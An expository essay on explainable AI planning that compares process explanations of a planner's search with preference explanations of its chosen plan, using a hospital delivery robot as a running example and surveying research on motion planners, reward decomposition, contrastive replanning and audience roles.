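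Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. The language model identified the right action in 15 of them. It also mentioned all the evidence the researchers were looking for in 15 answers, but this check did not cover whether the answers made sense.

The paper's example answer explains that the agent went left partly because moving down was too risky, and gives the risk of moving down as 34.1%. A few lines later, it gives the risk of moving down as 78.4% and the risk of going left as 58.4%. If the first figure were right, moving down would have been the safer choice. The answer also omits one of the four directions without explanation. A program that compared each number in the answer with the record could catch the contradiction.

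### Motion planners that explain failures

Robots also need motion planners, which work out how to move an arm or body through space without hitting anything. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) describes two planners that can explain their failures or compare their output with a path the user expected. The researchers tested both on a simulated Toyota robot.

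In one test, the robot had to move its arm from above a table to below it. The planner started with a straight path through the table and improved it in small steps, but no series of small improvements got the path out of the table. To explain the failure, the program tried random starting paths until one worked. It then reported that the planner had started from a bad path and would succeed from the new one.

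In another test, the user asked why the robot had not gone round the left side of a table. The planner had searched for 10 seconds. The program reran the planner with a longer limit, and after about 30 seconds it found a path close to the one the user expected. The program's explanation was that the planner would have found this path if it had been given 30 seconds. This planner samples possible positions at random, so one successful rerun makes the claim plausible but doesn't guarantee that another 30-second run would give the same result.

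Both are process explanations that require a new search after the question is asked. A log of the original run would show where the planner started and when it stopped, but not whether a different start or more time would have helped.

Other explanations from the same project concern the task's constraints rather than the search. When the robot couldn't grasp a water tap, the program tried removing different combinations of these constraints. It reported that the task would be possible without the speed limit and with the target 15 centimetres away. The user can learn from this what made the task impossible, whichever method the planner used.

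Brandão and colleagues showed the explanations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for every type of explanation, compared with 4 for the way their usual planners explained failures. Three wanted to know why the path round the left took longer to find, for example whether a narrow passage was the cause. Three others thought the planner should have tried several starting paths. This criticism of the planner suggests that a good process explanation can make a weakness in the search obvious.

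### Proving that no plan exists

If none of the random starting paths works, Brandão and colleagues' program can report only that the problem is "unfeasible or hard", because it cannot determine which. For planning tasks with a finite number of states, a planner can determine whether a plan exists by searching every state it can reach. But then the user has to trust that the program searched them all and contained no errors.

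A certificate of unsolvability removes the need for that trust. It is a set of states X that meets three conditions:

- the initial state s₀ is in X;
- no goal state is in X;
- for every state s in X and every action a possible in s, the next state δ(s, a) is also in X.

An agent that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it can never reach the goal. For example, if all three doors to the ward are locked, the store, lobby, corridor and garden form a certificate, because every move the robot can make from one of these four places keeps it within them. A separate program can check this without repeating the search.

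Chakraborti and colleagues report that Eriksson and colleagues developed certificates of this kind in 2017 and a system for generating formal proofs of unsolvability in 2018. Large tasks have too many states to list, so a certificate may be a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no tests for checking whether a state belongs to the set. Chakraborti and colleagues consider such certificates useful for debugging but too complicated for end users.

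Model checkers, which test whether a system can ever violate a rule, can produce the same result. Fox and colleagues suggest giving the checker the rule "the agent never reaches the goal". Any violation it finds is a plan, and if the rule holds in every reachable state, no plan exists. They add that proving no plan exists does not yet explain why.

An explanation for end users has to be much shorter. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes methods that point to a necessary goal the agent cannot reach. For the robot, the explanation would be "It has to get through one of the ward's doors, and they are all locked." The nurse can respond by finding a key. The certificate gives the developer reason to believe this explanation.

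### Is a heuristic value any use to the user?

Fox and colleagues doubt that users need to hear about the search. They argue that, in general, an explanation should not be the steps of an algorithm rewritten in ordinary language. Many planners choose actions by their heuristic distance to the goal, which they calculate from a simplified version of the task. For these planners, "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a true but obvious answer to "Why did you do that?" People ask that question because they believe the system has knowledge they lack.

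The hospital robot example strongly supports this objection. Its heuristic gives 2 for the lobby and 3 for the corridor, so the lobby looked closer to the goal, but the robot took the corridor. Quoting these values to the nurse would give her a reason for the route the robot didn't take. The robot can answer her question by saying "The corridor costs 8 and the lobby costs 10." It doesn't need to explain the search process as well, because A* with this heuristic always returns the best plan.

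Many planners offer no such guarantee. Suppose a time limit interrupts the search after step 2, and the robot takes the only complete route found so far, which goes through the lobby. The corridor is better by the hospital's cost function, so no truthful comparison of the two routes can justify the choice. The correct explanation is that the planner ran out of time. Brandão and colleagues' 10-second search is a real example. Fox and colleagues list a related question, whether ten more minutes would produce a significantly better plan, and answering it also requires information about the search.

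Pruning can have the same effect. To save memory, some planners keep only the most promising entries on their list. If the robot's planner kept only one entry, the tie-break after step 1 would make it keep the lobby and discard the corridor, and the robot would again take the worst of the three routes.

When a heuristic is poor, its value can explain the planner's choice. Suppose a developer enters 8 instead of 3 for the minutes remaining from the corridor. The corridor's f becomes 11, so the planner examines the lobby and then the garden, finds a garden route that takes 9 minutes, and stops. The corridor route would have taken 8. A developer who sees the wrong estimate in the trace can correct it, while the times of the finished routes would show only that something had gone wrong.

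The objection therefore applies to giving end users raw heuristic values, but not to process explanations in general. For example, a nurse who is told "The planner ran out of time before it checked the corridor" can ask the robot to plan again without seeing any heuristic values.

Sometimes explaining a choice requires examining a plan that the search never considered. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when she could capture the enemy queen. The program's chess knowledge may have steered the search away from the capture because it leads to an obviously bad exchange. The search record then contains nothing about what happens after the capture, so the program has to run a new search to answer her.

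A faithful answer would distinguish the original search, which skipped the capture, from the one the program has just run, which shows what the student would lose. If the new search instead shows that the capture is good, the program should change its recommendation. Even then, Baier and Kaisers warn against judging the original search by hindsight, since skipping the capture may have been the best use of limited time.

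## How can a planner explain its ranking?

The robot can explain to the bystander why the corridor is better than another route by subtracting the other route's cost from the corridor's and splitting the difference into one part for each feature. Lower costs are better, so negative parts favor the corridor and positive parts favor the other route.

| Corridor compared with | Travel time | Disturbances | Difference in cost |
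|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 2 minutes more: +2 | 2 fewer: −4 | −2 |
| Garden | 3 minutes less: −3 | 1 more: +2 | −1 |

The reason for preferring the corridor depends on the foil, the route it is compared with. The corridor disturbs fewer patients than the lobby route and is quicker than the garden route. If the robot gave only the corridor's figures, six minutes and one disturbance, the bystander would not learn how the corridor compares with either alternative.

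### Which weights lead to the same choice?

The table uses the hospital's weight of 2, which a nurse may not agree with. If w stands for the weight on disturbances, the routes cost

- lobby: 4 + 3w
- corridor: 6 + w
- garden: 9

The corridor beats the lobby when 6 + w < 4 + 3w, so w must be more than 1. It beats the garden when 6 + w < 9, so w must be less than 3. The robot could therefore say, "The corridor is the best route if avoiding one disturbance is worth more than one minute but less than three."

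The nurse learns more from this range than from the totals of 8, 9 and 10, which mix minutes with penalties and don't show whether a slightly different weight would have changed the choice. She can use the range to compare the robot's priorities with her own. If she thinks avoiding a disturbance is worth two and a half minutes, she still wants the corridor, even though she disagrees with the hospital's weight. If she thinks it is worth five minutes, she would want the garden, and she knows that she disagrees with the hospital's priorities rather than the planner's arithmetic.

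A*'s search record doesn't contain enough information to calculate this range, because the search never examined the garden. Someone has to calculate the garden route's time and disturbances afterwards. If the garden route disturbed one patient, its total would be 9 + w and it would lose to the corridor at every weight, so the range would have no upper limit.

### Trade-offs under uncertainty

Comparing every route is impractical in a large building, especially when a route's outcome is uncertain. Sukkerd and colleagues developed a method for this situation. Their robot might hit an obstacle, so its planner uses expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes. It looks for the policy with the lowest weighted sum of expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness.

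The designer first has to describe the task so that these concerns stay separate. For example, each location has a label (public, semi-private or private), and each stretch of path has a length and a density of obstacles. The program can then evaluate any policy on each concern. It reports collisions and travel time as numbers, such as 0.8 expected collisions. It describes intrusiveness in words, such as "non-intrusive at 5 locations and somewhat intrusive at 2 locations", because a sum of arbitrary penalties has no clear meaning.

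Next, the program looks for alternatives by planning again for each concern, requiring a better value for that concern than the chosen policy achieves. The alternatives are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy improves on them in one respect without being worse in another. This prevents the program from making its choice look good by comparing it with a bad policy. If the required improvement is small, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen policy, so the designer can require a larger one.

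Finally, the program puts the gains and losses into a template. For the hospital robot, the result would be:

"I could arrive two minutes sooner by going through the lobby instead. However, this would disturb two more patients. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra disturbances."

It would also explain that crossing the garden would avoid one disturbance but take three more minutes. A listener can infer from the first answer that avoiding a disturbance is worth more than one minute to the robot, and from the second that it is worth less than three. The listener therefore learns the range of weights, even though neither answer mentions them.

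### Splitting a learned value

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error. For each action a in a state s, it estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from taking that action and then following its policy. It usually takes the action with the highest value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) points out that this single value can't show whether a car in a racing game swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

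Their solution is to keep the types of reward separate during training, so that the agent learns a value Q_c(s, a) for each type c and adds them up to choose an action. The explanation for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ is the set of differences

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂),

which a bar chart can display. Unlike the hospital robot's costs, these numbers are learned predictions, and higher values are better. The chart explains one action at a time, whereas Sukkerd's method compares entire policies.

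A chart with ten or more bars is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a "minimal sufficient explanation". Suppose a robot prefers turning left to turning right, and the differences are +5 for disturbances, +3 for collisions, +1 for battery use, −6 for travel time and −1 for noise. The program then does the following:

1. It adds up the disadvantages of turning left, which come to 7.
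2. It takes the advantages in order of size until they exceed 7. Disturbances and collisions are enough, since 5 + 3 = 8.
3. It removes the smaller of these two advantages, which leaves 5, and finds the fewest disadvantages that exceed 5. Travel time is enough by itself.

The planner ranks this plan higher because fewer disturbances and collisions outweigh the longer journey. The third step shows that both advantages are necessary, because fewer disturbances alone would not have made up for the extra time. The explanation can leave out battery use and noise.

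The separate values also have to be correct. An earlier method, HRA, learned the value of each type of reward as if the agent would pursue only that type from the next step on. In a small grid world, an HRA agent directly below a treasure chest kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and according to its separate values, the agent expected to collect some gold later as well as the treasure. It never went to get the gold. A bar chart of these values would have shown why the agent chose its action but misrepresented what it would achieve.

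Juozapaitis and colleagues fix this by updating all the values according to the action that is best overall. If s′ is the next state, the two methods move Q_c(s, a) towards different targets:

- HRA: r_c + γ × (the highest Q_c available in s′)
- the corrected method: r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, γ discounts later rewards, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in s′. Under standard conditions, the corrected values provably converge to the true ones if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover the neural networks that larger tasks require. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later projects that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

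### Replanning with the user's foil

In Sukkerd's method, the program chooses the foils. Users often have their own, but may specify only part of a plan, such as one action they expected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the user's suggestion into a constraint and run the planner again.

The main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on the right shelves. The original plan takes 20.003 minutes, and Jerry moves both pallets. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second one. The program adds a fact to the model that becomes true only when Tom loads that pallet, and makes this fact part of the goal, so every valid plan must include that action. The planner finds a plan that takes 23.502 minutes, and a separate program checks it against the original model. The user then sees the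 two plans side by side with the differences highlighted.

The user learns that her suggestion adds about three and a half minutes, but she has to read the plans to find out why. Two robots can't be in the same place, and in the new plan Jerry waits beside the shelf for 11 minutes while Tom prepares another shelf, comes back for the pallet and takes it away.

Other constraints can ban an action, change the order of two actions or restrict an action to a certain period. The user can also combine constraints by asking further questions. For the hospital robot, the constraint "go through the garden" would make the planner build the route that A* never examined and calculate its cost.

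The new plan may include the user's suggestion without using it. When the user asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner had him prepare it and then continued as before. The user presumably had a purpose in mind for that shelf, and this plan doesn't show whether her idea would have worked. Krarup and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanations can't directly answer questions about the planning process. Their method treats the planner as a separate program and needs only its plans.

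More recent work looks for the cause of the difference in cost. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, remove details from the model until the original plan and the user's alternative are as close in quality as possible. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send a parcel with a different truck, which is too heavy for a bridge and has to take a longer route. Without the bridge's weight limit, both plans would cost the same, so the program reports the limit as the cause.

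There may be several ways to make the costs equal. In the hospital, the program could ignore all disturbances. Requiring the lobby would then add no cost, because the lobby would be the best route overall, at a cost of 4. But this would also change the robot's original choice. If the program instead removed just one of the lobby's three disturbances, the lobby's cost would fall to 8, equal to the corridor's unchanged cost.

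Krarup and colleagues measure how far a change closes the gap ("convergence") and how much it alters the cost of the original plan ("perturbation"). Ignoring all disturbances and removing just one both close the gap of 2 completely, so each has a convergence of 1. Ignoring all disturbances lowers the best cost from 8 to 4, a perturbation of 4/8 = 0.5. Removing one has a perturbation of 0, so the better explanation is "The lobby would be just as good if it had one less patient to disturb." *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) reports that people also leave out task details in this way when explaining why one plan is worse.

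### Goals that conflict

A single alternative plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question, and it doesn't show whether every other alternative would have the same drawback. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that answers questions with statements about all possible plans.

The user lists properties that a plan may or may not have. The program then finds every minimal unsolvable set, which is a set of properties that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan could satisfy the rest if any one were removed. In one example, two trucks with three units of fuel each have to deliver five packages. The user lists 11 properties, and the program finds ten minimal unsolvable sets. One of these sets contains "the red truck does not use the road between the cafe and the packing station" and "the same truck carries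 packages 0 and 2".

If the user asks why the plan doesn't avoid that road, the tool can answer that avoiding the road would rule out carrying both packages in the same truck. This claim covers every plan within the fuel limit, so it is stronger than replanning can support.

In the hospital, the properties "disturbs nobody" and "arrives within eight minutes" form a minimal unsolvable set, so the robot could tell a nurse that any route which disturbs nobody would take more than eight minutes. She would then know the trade-off, but not why the hospital prefers speed to complete quiet. Eifler and Hoffmann designed their tool to provide the facts about such trade-offs and leave the preference to the user, because they assume that people's preferences are hard to find out and that a single number can't express them.

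### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Some agents choose among ready-made ways of achieving a goal without calculating a total cost. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) represents these options as a goal tree, which breaks a goal into smaller goals and eventually into actions. The paper's agents have beliefs about the situation, desires (goals) and "valuings", the psychologist Bertram Malle's term for statements that directly express a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome.

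Their example is an academic called Jo who wants coffee. The kitchen has bad free coffee, but the machine requires a staff card. His colleague Ann has a good machine in her office, and a shop further away sells even better coffee. Jo cares most about quality, then about money and then about distance. If he goes to the shop, the program explains the choice by collecting

- the belief that made the shop possible (he had money);
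- any belief that ruled out another option (Ann was not in her office);
- his preference for the shop over the options that were still available (its coffee is better than the kitchen's).

Only the last of these is a preference explanation. Jo couldn't use Ann's machine, so preference doesn't explain why he chose the shop over it. If Ann had been in, the program would have included her coffee in the comparison. The program can also mention what Jo wanted, which later step an action prepared for, and what he had tried without success.

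The comparison doesn't need numerical weights. If quality decided the choice, the program can state that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If Jo chose the kitchen, it can explain that he did so despite the poor quality, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. *Ex-Plan* (Davies and Esfandiari, 2026) describes a related method for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. The method uses a record of what the agent did to answer questions of the form "Why X rather than Y?"

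### Weights that nobody chose deliberately

A preference explanation can make an arbitrary weight sound like a considered judgement. For example, a technician may have tried several weights and stopped at 2 because the robot's routes looked reasonable. The explanation "The hospital counts each disturbance as two minutes" would then describe the program accurately, but it would wrongly suggest that the hospital had chosen that trade-off.

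Learning agents have the same problem, because they may prefer an action for a reward that was only meant to help them learn. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the rewards for a safe landing from these "shaping" rewards, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Separate values for each reward can reveal when a shaping reward explains the agent's preference. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses such values to help designers improve an agent over repeated attempts.

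For the hospital robot, the range of weights that produce the same route shows how much the technician's choice matters. The robot takes the corridor at any weight between 1 and 3, so a careful decision would probably have produced the same route. If the range had been 1.9 to 2.1, the route would have depended on the technician happening to choose a weight near 2, and the robot should say that this weight was provisional.

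A planner that doesn't know the user's preferences can also offer several plans. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) proposes choosing a set of plans that differ as much as possible, for example by maximising the average distance between pairs of plans. This assumes that a user is less likely to find very different plans equally good, so a varied set is more likely to contain one she likes. The robot could show the nurse all three routes with their times and disturbances and let her choose.

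Even a weight that was chosen deliberately can become outdated. Sukkerd and colleagues think an agent's objectives will inevitably differ somewhat from its user's preferences, partly because those preferences change over time and between situations.

### Goals without a common scale

People may object to any exchange rate between minutes and patients' rest. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) avoids one by calling a plan better only if all its qualities are better. When the qualities conflict, neither plan counts as better. This rule is cautious, but it would not let the hospital robot rank any of its routes, because in each pair one is quicker and the other disturbs fewer patients.

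Ranking the concerns by importance, as Jo does, settles more comparisons between plans. But if avoiding disturbances always comes first, the robot has to cross the garden even if that takes an hour. Winikoff and colleagues therefore allow less important concerns to override the most important one. From the word "despite" in an explanation, the listener can tell that this has happened, but not how large the other advantages had to be.

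Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose building work lengthens the corridor route from six minutes to eight. Its weighted sum is now 8 + w, which is lower than the lobby's only if w is more than 2 and lower than the garden's only if w is less than 1. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the planner will never choose the corridor. Yet a manager who wants the quickest route with at most one disturbance would choose it. Sukkerd's method of setting a limit on one concern and planning again can find such a route.

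### When the foil is better

Sometimes the user's suggestion is better than the robot's plan. Krarup and colleagues think the program should acknowledge this and explain which differences make the new plan better. They tested their method on 12 planning problems with randomly generated questions. None of the questions about the easier problems led to a better plan, but many of those about the harder problems did. In the best case, the added constraint shortened a plan from about 256 units of time to 171.

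This happened even though the questions weren't designed to find weaknesses in the plans. Krarup and colleagues explain that a constraint can narrow the search and make good plans easier to find. The original planner never rejected the better plan, so the user needs a process explanation, just as she would if a time limit had interrupted the search.

The planner found no plan in time for 86 of the 840 constrained problems, but this doesn't prove that the suggestions were impossible. If a planner can't guarantee the best plan, a poor alternative shows only that the planner found nothing better that included the user's suggestion.

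### Norms as reasons

People often explain their choices by citing social norms. Langley's example is a pedestrian who took an indirect path to avoid walking across a neighbour's lawn. An agent can treat a norm as a constraint that rules out certain plans, or as a penalty that it weighs against other things.

Suppose the hospital bans robots from the lobby during visiting hours. If the planner treats the ban as a constraint, the lobby route isn't a candidate plan, and the robot should answer "I'm not allowed in there." A designer could get the same behaviour with a penalty of 1,000 for entering the lobby. But an explanation based on that penalty would suggest that saving enough time could justify breaking the rule, which the hospital may not believe.

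However, the ban may not be why the robot chose the corridor. With a weight of 2 on disturbances, the robot would take the corridor even if the lobby were open to it. With a weight of 0.5, the lobby would total 5.5 and the corridor 6.5, so the robot would take the lobby if it weren't banned. Running the planner again without the ban shows whether the ban changed the route.

Constraints are not enough when norms conflict. If the robot must also deliver urgent blood within five minutes, it can't obey both rules, because only the lobby route is quick enough. It has to weigh the rules against each other, and a good explanation would include which rule it broke and why. Langley argues that agents need to handle such trade-offs, as well as circumstances that make breaking a norm more acceptable without making it less serious.

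He hypothesizes that an agent that can explain its decisions and follow norms will need no further abilities to justify itself in terms of those norms. He says researchers should test this, since norms may require richer explanations than ordinary goals do.

### Objectives that the user never sees

A robot's explanation can be accurate and still leave out the most important reason for its behaviour. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) describes a robot that takes one of the shortest available paths to a flag, passing several advertisements on the way. The robot can truthfully explain that it is too wide for the gap on another path. But its designer wanted people to see the advertisements, so they narrowed the gap with boxes and started the robot facing away from the other route.

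Splitting the robot's cost into parts would not reveal this, because its cost function counts only its actions. The robot isn't seeking out advertisements. The designer influenced the result through the surroundings and the starting position.

Caglar and colleagues therefore add a second explanation. The program first corrects the user's beliefs about the robot until the plan makes sense. It then establishes that every optimal plan in this environment serves the designer's goal, and looks for a different design choice that would have allowed an optimal plan that doesn't serve that goal. In the example, the robot could have taken a path without advertisements if the designer had left out the boxes and turned the robot to face the other way.

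The program can't discover the designer's goal, so someone has to suggest one. The designer may have good reason to keep it secret, so Caglar and colleagues expect users or outside parties to run such programs. There may also be no change that would have avoided the designer's goal. On small test problems, the combined explanations took about 8 to 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for explaining only the robot.

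Knowing about the designer's goal didn't help people resist it. Caglar and colleagues asked 120 people to approve the robot's path or choose another. They paid everyone a fixed amount, so watching advertisements took up participants' time without earning them more. When there were two paths, people who heard only the robot's reasons chose the one without advertisements 55.8% of the time. People who also heard the designer's reasons chose it 18.3% of the time, and they trusted the designer more.

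Some participants seem to have taken the designer's goal as an instruction. One wrote that avoiding the advertisements might mean "failing the brief". Each advertisement took only a few seconds, and Caglar and colleagues think this was too short to make people put their own interests first.

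## Who is expected to want which explanation, and why?

Researchers in explainable planning generally expect people who use a planner to want preference explanations, and people who build or debug one to want process explanations. If this is right, the hospital robot can give the ward staff a comparison of routes and keep its search record for the engineers. Otherwise, the comparison won't answer some of the staff's questions.

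### Three roles

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three roles. An end user works with the planner or has a stake in its plans. A domain designer writes the planner's model of the task, and an algorithm designer develops the search method. In most real applications the two designers are different people and may share no expertise.

At the hospital, the end users include a nurse who waits for supplies and a manager who decides how much patients' rest should count. A modeller enters the travel times and disturbances, and a search engineer maintains the A* program.

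Chakraborti and colleagues also mark which explanations suit each role:

| Role | Steps of the algorithm | Help with reasoning about the task, such as comparing a plan with a foil | Corrections to mistaken beliefs about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | no | yes | yes |
| Domain designer | no | yes | not applicable |
| Algorithm designer | yes | no | no |

They write that model-based explanations "are more useful to end users", but cite no experiment that compares the two. Their claim is also broader than the hypothesis, because not all model-based explanations are about preferences. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) makes a similar distinction between explanations that help expert users debug a system and everyday explanations, which can also cover why the system made a decision.

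Baier and colleagues make a slightly different claim, that an explanation of the algorithm can "illuminate its operation to more technical end-users". Their distinction depends on a person's technical knowledge rather than their job. A nurse who writes software in her spare time is an end user in both accounts, but only Baier and colleagues give a reason to expect her to want the search explained.

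Researchers could test the hypothesis by offering people both kinds of explanation for the same plan and counting how many choose the preference explanation. A strong version of the hypothesis predicts that more than half of end users will choose it, but less than half of builders. A weak version predicts only that the share will be higher among end users. If 90% of nurses (end users) and 70% of engineers (builders) chose the preference explanation, the result would fit only the weak version. Neither version predicts which explanation helps people more. A nurse might choose the search explanation out of curiosity but make better decisions with the preference explanation.

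*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* cautions that most work on explainable AI relies on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Planning researchers probably have better intuitions about search engineers than about nurses.

### What each person can change

One argument for the hypothesis is that people want explanations of things they can change. The search engineer can change the heuristic, and the trace shows her that the planner examined the lobby unnecessarily. "The corridor costs 8 and the lobby costs 10" doesn't help her improve the heuristic, since those numbers don't depend on the search method. The nurse can't edit the heuristic, but she can send the robot another way if she disagrees with the trade-off. The manager can change the weight on disturbances, so it helps him to know that the robot will take the corridor at any weight between 1 and 3.

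The modeller is harder to match to one kind of explanation. Suppose she forgets to enter the leg from the corridor to the ward. The heuristic takes its times from the floor plan, so it still gives the corridor an estimate of 3 minutes. The planner examines the lobby and finds a route of cost 10, then examines the corridor and finds no onward route. It then finds the garden route at a cost of 9, so the robot crosses the garden.

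"The garden costs 9 and the lobby costs 10" is a correct preference explanation, but it leaves out the corridor. The trace includes "no way on from the corridor", which leads the modeller to her mistake. She could also have found it by asking "Why not the corridor?", but only if she already suspected a problem there.

According to the survey's table, domain designers have no use for the steps of the algorithm. Yet the survey's example of an algorithm-based explanation is WEB PLANNER, whose pictures of the search helped a student find missing preconditions in a model. The survey also departs from its table elsewhere. It recommends certificates of unsolvability, which it classes as help with reasoning about the task, to algorithm designers as well as domain designers. It also describes a tool that uses model reconciliation to help domain designers whose models have no solutions or unexpected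 ones.

End users can sometimes influence the search too, for example by asking the planner to take longer or to explore a particular option further. If the argument is right, they will want process explanations whenever they have such controls.

### What they already know

The nurse knows about patients and corridors but has probably never heard of an open list, which is a good reason to avoid the term. She can still follow an explanation of the search, such as "The planner skipped the garden because going through it couldn't have led to a better plan." Explanations of preference can be just as obscure. For example, a chart of learned Q-values would mean little to her, even though it shows only why an agent favours one action.

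What people need to find out also depends on what they already know. The search engineer knows how A* works but may not know why the hospital counts a disturbance as two minutes. The nurse may understand that trade-off but wonder whether the robot considered the garden. If people ask about what they don't know, the reverse of the hypothesis could be true.

Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, propose changing the level of description to suit the listener. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions. The framework starts from a log of what the agent did and translates it into more abstract events at three levels:

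- The implementation level is for developers. Its events are those of the programming language Jason, such as receiving a message, selecting a plan or suspending a goal.
- The design level is for designers and describes beliefs, goals and intentions.
- The domain level is for end users and domain experts, and describes what the system is supposed to do for them.

Each level has its own rule for linking an event to its cause. At the implementation level, a simple rule is to explain an event by the nearest goal that belongs to the same intention. At the design level, a new goal explains a new intention, which explains an action. People can ask for an explanation at any level.

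For the hospital robot, a developer might read that the program selected plan 12 when a delivery request arrived. A designer might read that the robot intended to enter the corridor because its goal was to reach the ward, and the nurse might read that the robot was bringing the supplies she had ordered. None of these explanations compares the corridor with the lobby. The framework varies the vocabulary and the amount of technical detail, so it would not show whether different people want different *kinds* of explanation. Yan and colleagues' prototype also covers only the implementation and design levels, and they leave the end-user level to future work.

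### How much they can take in

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that users have much less computational ability than a planner. Even with the same model, a user can't work out the best plan as the planner can, so the explanation has to supply the reasoning the user can't do.

A comparison of two plans is usually much shorter than a trace of the search. If the robot chose among three exits at each of ten junctions, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. A good heuristic would let the planner skip most of them, but a full trace could still be very long. Comparing two routes on time and disturbances takes only four numbers.

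This is a strong argument against giving anyone a raw trace, even the search engineer, who can't read millions of entries. It is weaker against process explanations, because they can be as short as "The planner ran out of time", while a preference explanation with a dozen competing concerns could fill a page. Langley recommends giving no more detail than the listener needs to understand the reasons for a decision. This advice applies equally to both kinds of explanation.

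### What they have to answer for

The nurse may have to explain to a doctor why the supplies were late. The manager may have to defend the hospital's priorities to patients, and the search engineer has to make sure the planner returns the lowest-cost route. These duties fit the hypothesis well on an ordinary day.

These expectations fit less well after an accident. Suppose the robot knocks someone over in the corridor and an inspector asks the manager whether the robot had considered the garden. The manager can calculate afterwards that the garden would have cost 9, but this doesn't answer the question. Although he is still an end user, he needs the search record, which shows that the planner had an estimate for the garden and never examined it.

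The inspector doesn't clearly belong to any of the three roles. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* calls the classification broad and notes that finer ones are possible. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) divides audiences into regular users, expert users and outside parties who don't use the system. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) keeps the three roles but adds legal and business perspectives, including the right to an explanation under the European Union's data protection law.

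### Does the task matter more than the role?

Engineers spend much of their time looking for faults, while nurses spend much of theirs deciding whether to rely on equipment. If engineers prefer process explanations, it may be because of the task they are doing. In *Why these Explanations?*, Lim, Yang and colleagues (2019) propose choosing types of explanation based on what people want to achieve with them.

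On this view, an engineer who has to approve a route should want the same comparison as a nurse. A nurse who has to find out why the robot stood still for 40 seconds should want to know about the search. Researchers can't separate the two hypotheses by observing people at work, because role and task usually go together. They would have to give both tasks to both groups. The results might look like these invented ones:

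| Share choosing the preference explanation | Approving a route | Looking for a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 80% | 30% |
| Engineers | 75% | 20% |

Here, changing the task makes a difference of 50 to 55 percentage points, while changing the role makes a difference of only 5 to 10. A designer could therefore predict a user's choice of explanation far better from her task alone than from her role alone.

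### The same person at different moments

Before a nurse approves a delivery robot's route, she may want to know why the planner preferred it. If the robot turns the wrong way, she may want to know whether it changed its plan or she misunderstood the task. If it never arrives, she may ask whether the planner found a route. When the hospital audits its deliveries a month later, she may need both the planner's ranking of routes and the record of its search.

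Langley and colleagues expected people to insist that agents justify, or at least clarify, "every aspect" of their decision-making. They mention two end users reacting to a surprise, a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn and a commander whose robot abandons a high-priority goal. They also describe a debriefing in which a robot summarises its mission and then answers a supervisor's questions, giving more detail on request. The supervisor could then ask about the search without reading about it first.

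Baier and colleagues list the timing of explanations as an open question. An agent could treat explaining as one more action and plan when to do it. They add that one agent can explain for several purposes, such as challenging a user or helping a team cooperate.

A person's ability to follow an explanation also changes during the day. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026) notes that a roboticist may find an explanation too demanding late in a shift, even if it suited them earlier. The paper's system, COMPASS, adjusts the explanations that a language model writes about a plan, choosing between two levels of detail, two tones and three formats. It can't measure a person's attention or understanding directly, so it uses probabilities from an imperfect predictor.

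COMPASS also learns from the explanations that people with a similar background have accepted or rejected. It estimates the chance that they will accept an option as

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

and gives the option a score of

5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88,

where κ is 1 if the option suits the person's current state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. If nurses have accepted seven out of eight short explanations, r is 0.8. A short explanation then scores about 17.3 for a nurse whom it suits and 11.2 for one whom it doesn't. Because the system doesn't know which state she is in, it weights the possible scores by their probabilities.

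Vázquez and colleagues designed explanations for AI experts, domain experts and non-experts, but all three groups receive an account of the plan and its trade-offs. The system treats the planner as a black box, so even the AI experts learn nothing about the search. A developer could add explanations of how the planner searched alongside explanations of why it preferred its plan, and see which kind each group accepted at different times. Acceptance would only show what people liked, though, and they might like an explanation they had misunderstood.

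### People affected by the decision

The robot takes the corridor, where it disturbs one patient, because going through the garden would take three minutes longer. The patient could learn how the planner found this route, or that the hospital treats disturbing her as equal to two extra minutes of travel. Neither explanation would cover why two minutes is a fair figure, who chose it or how she could object.

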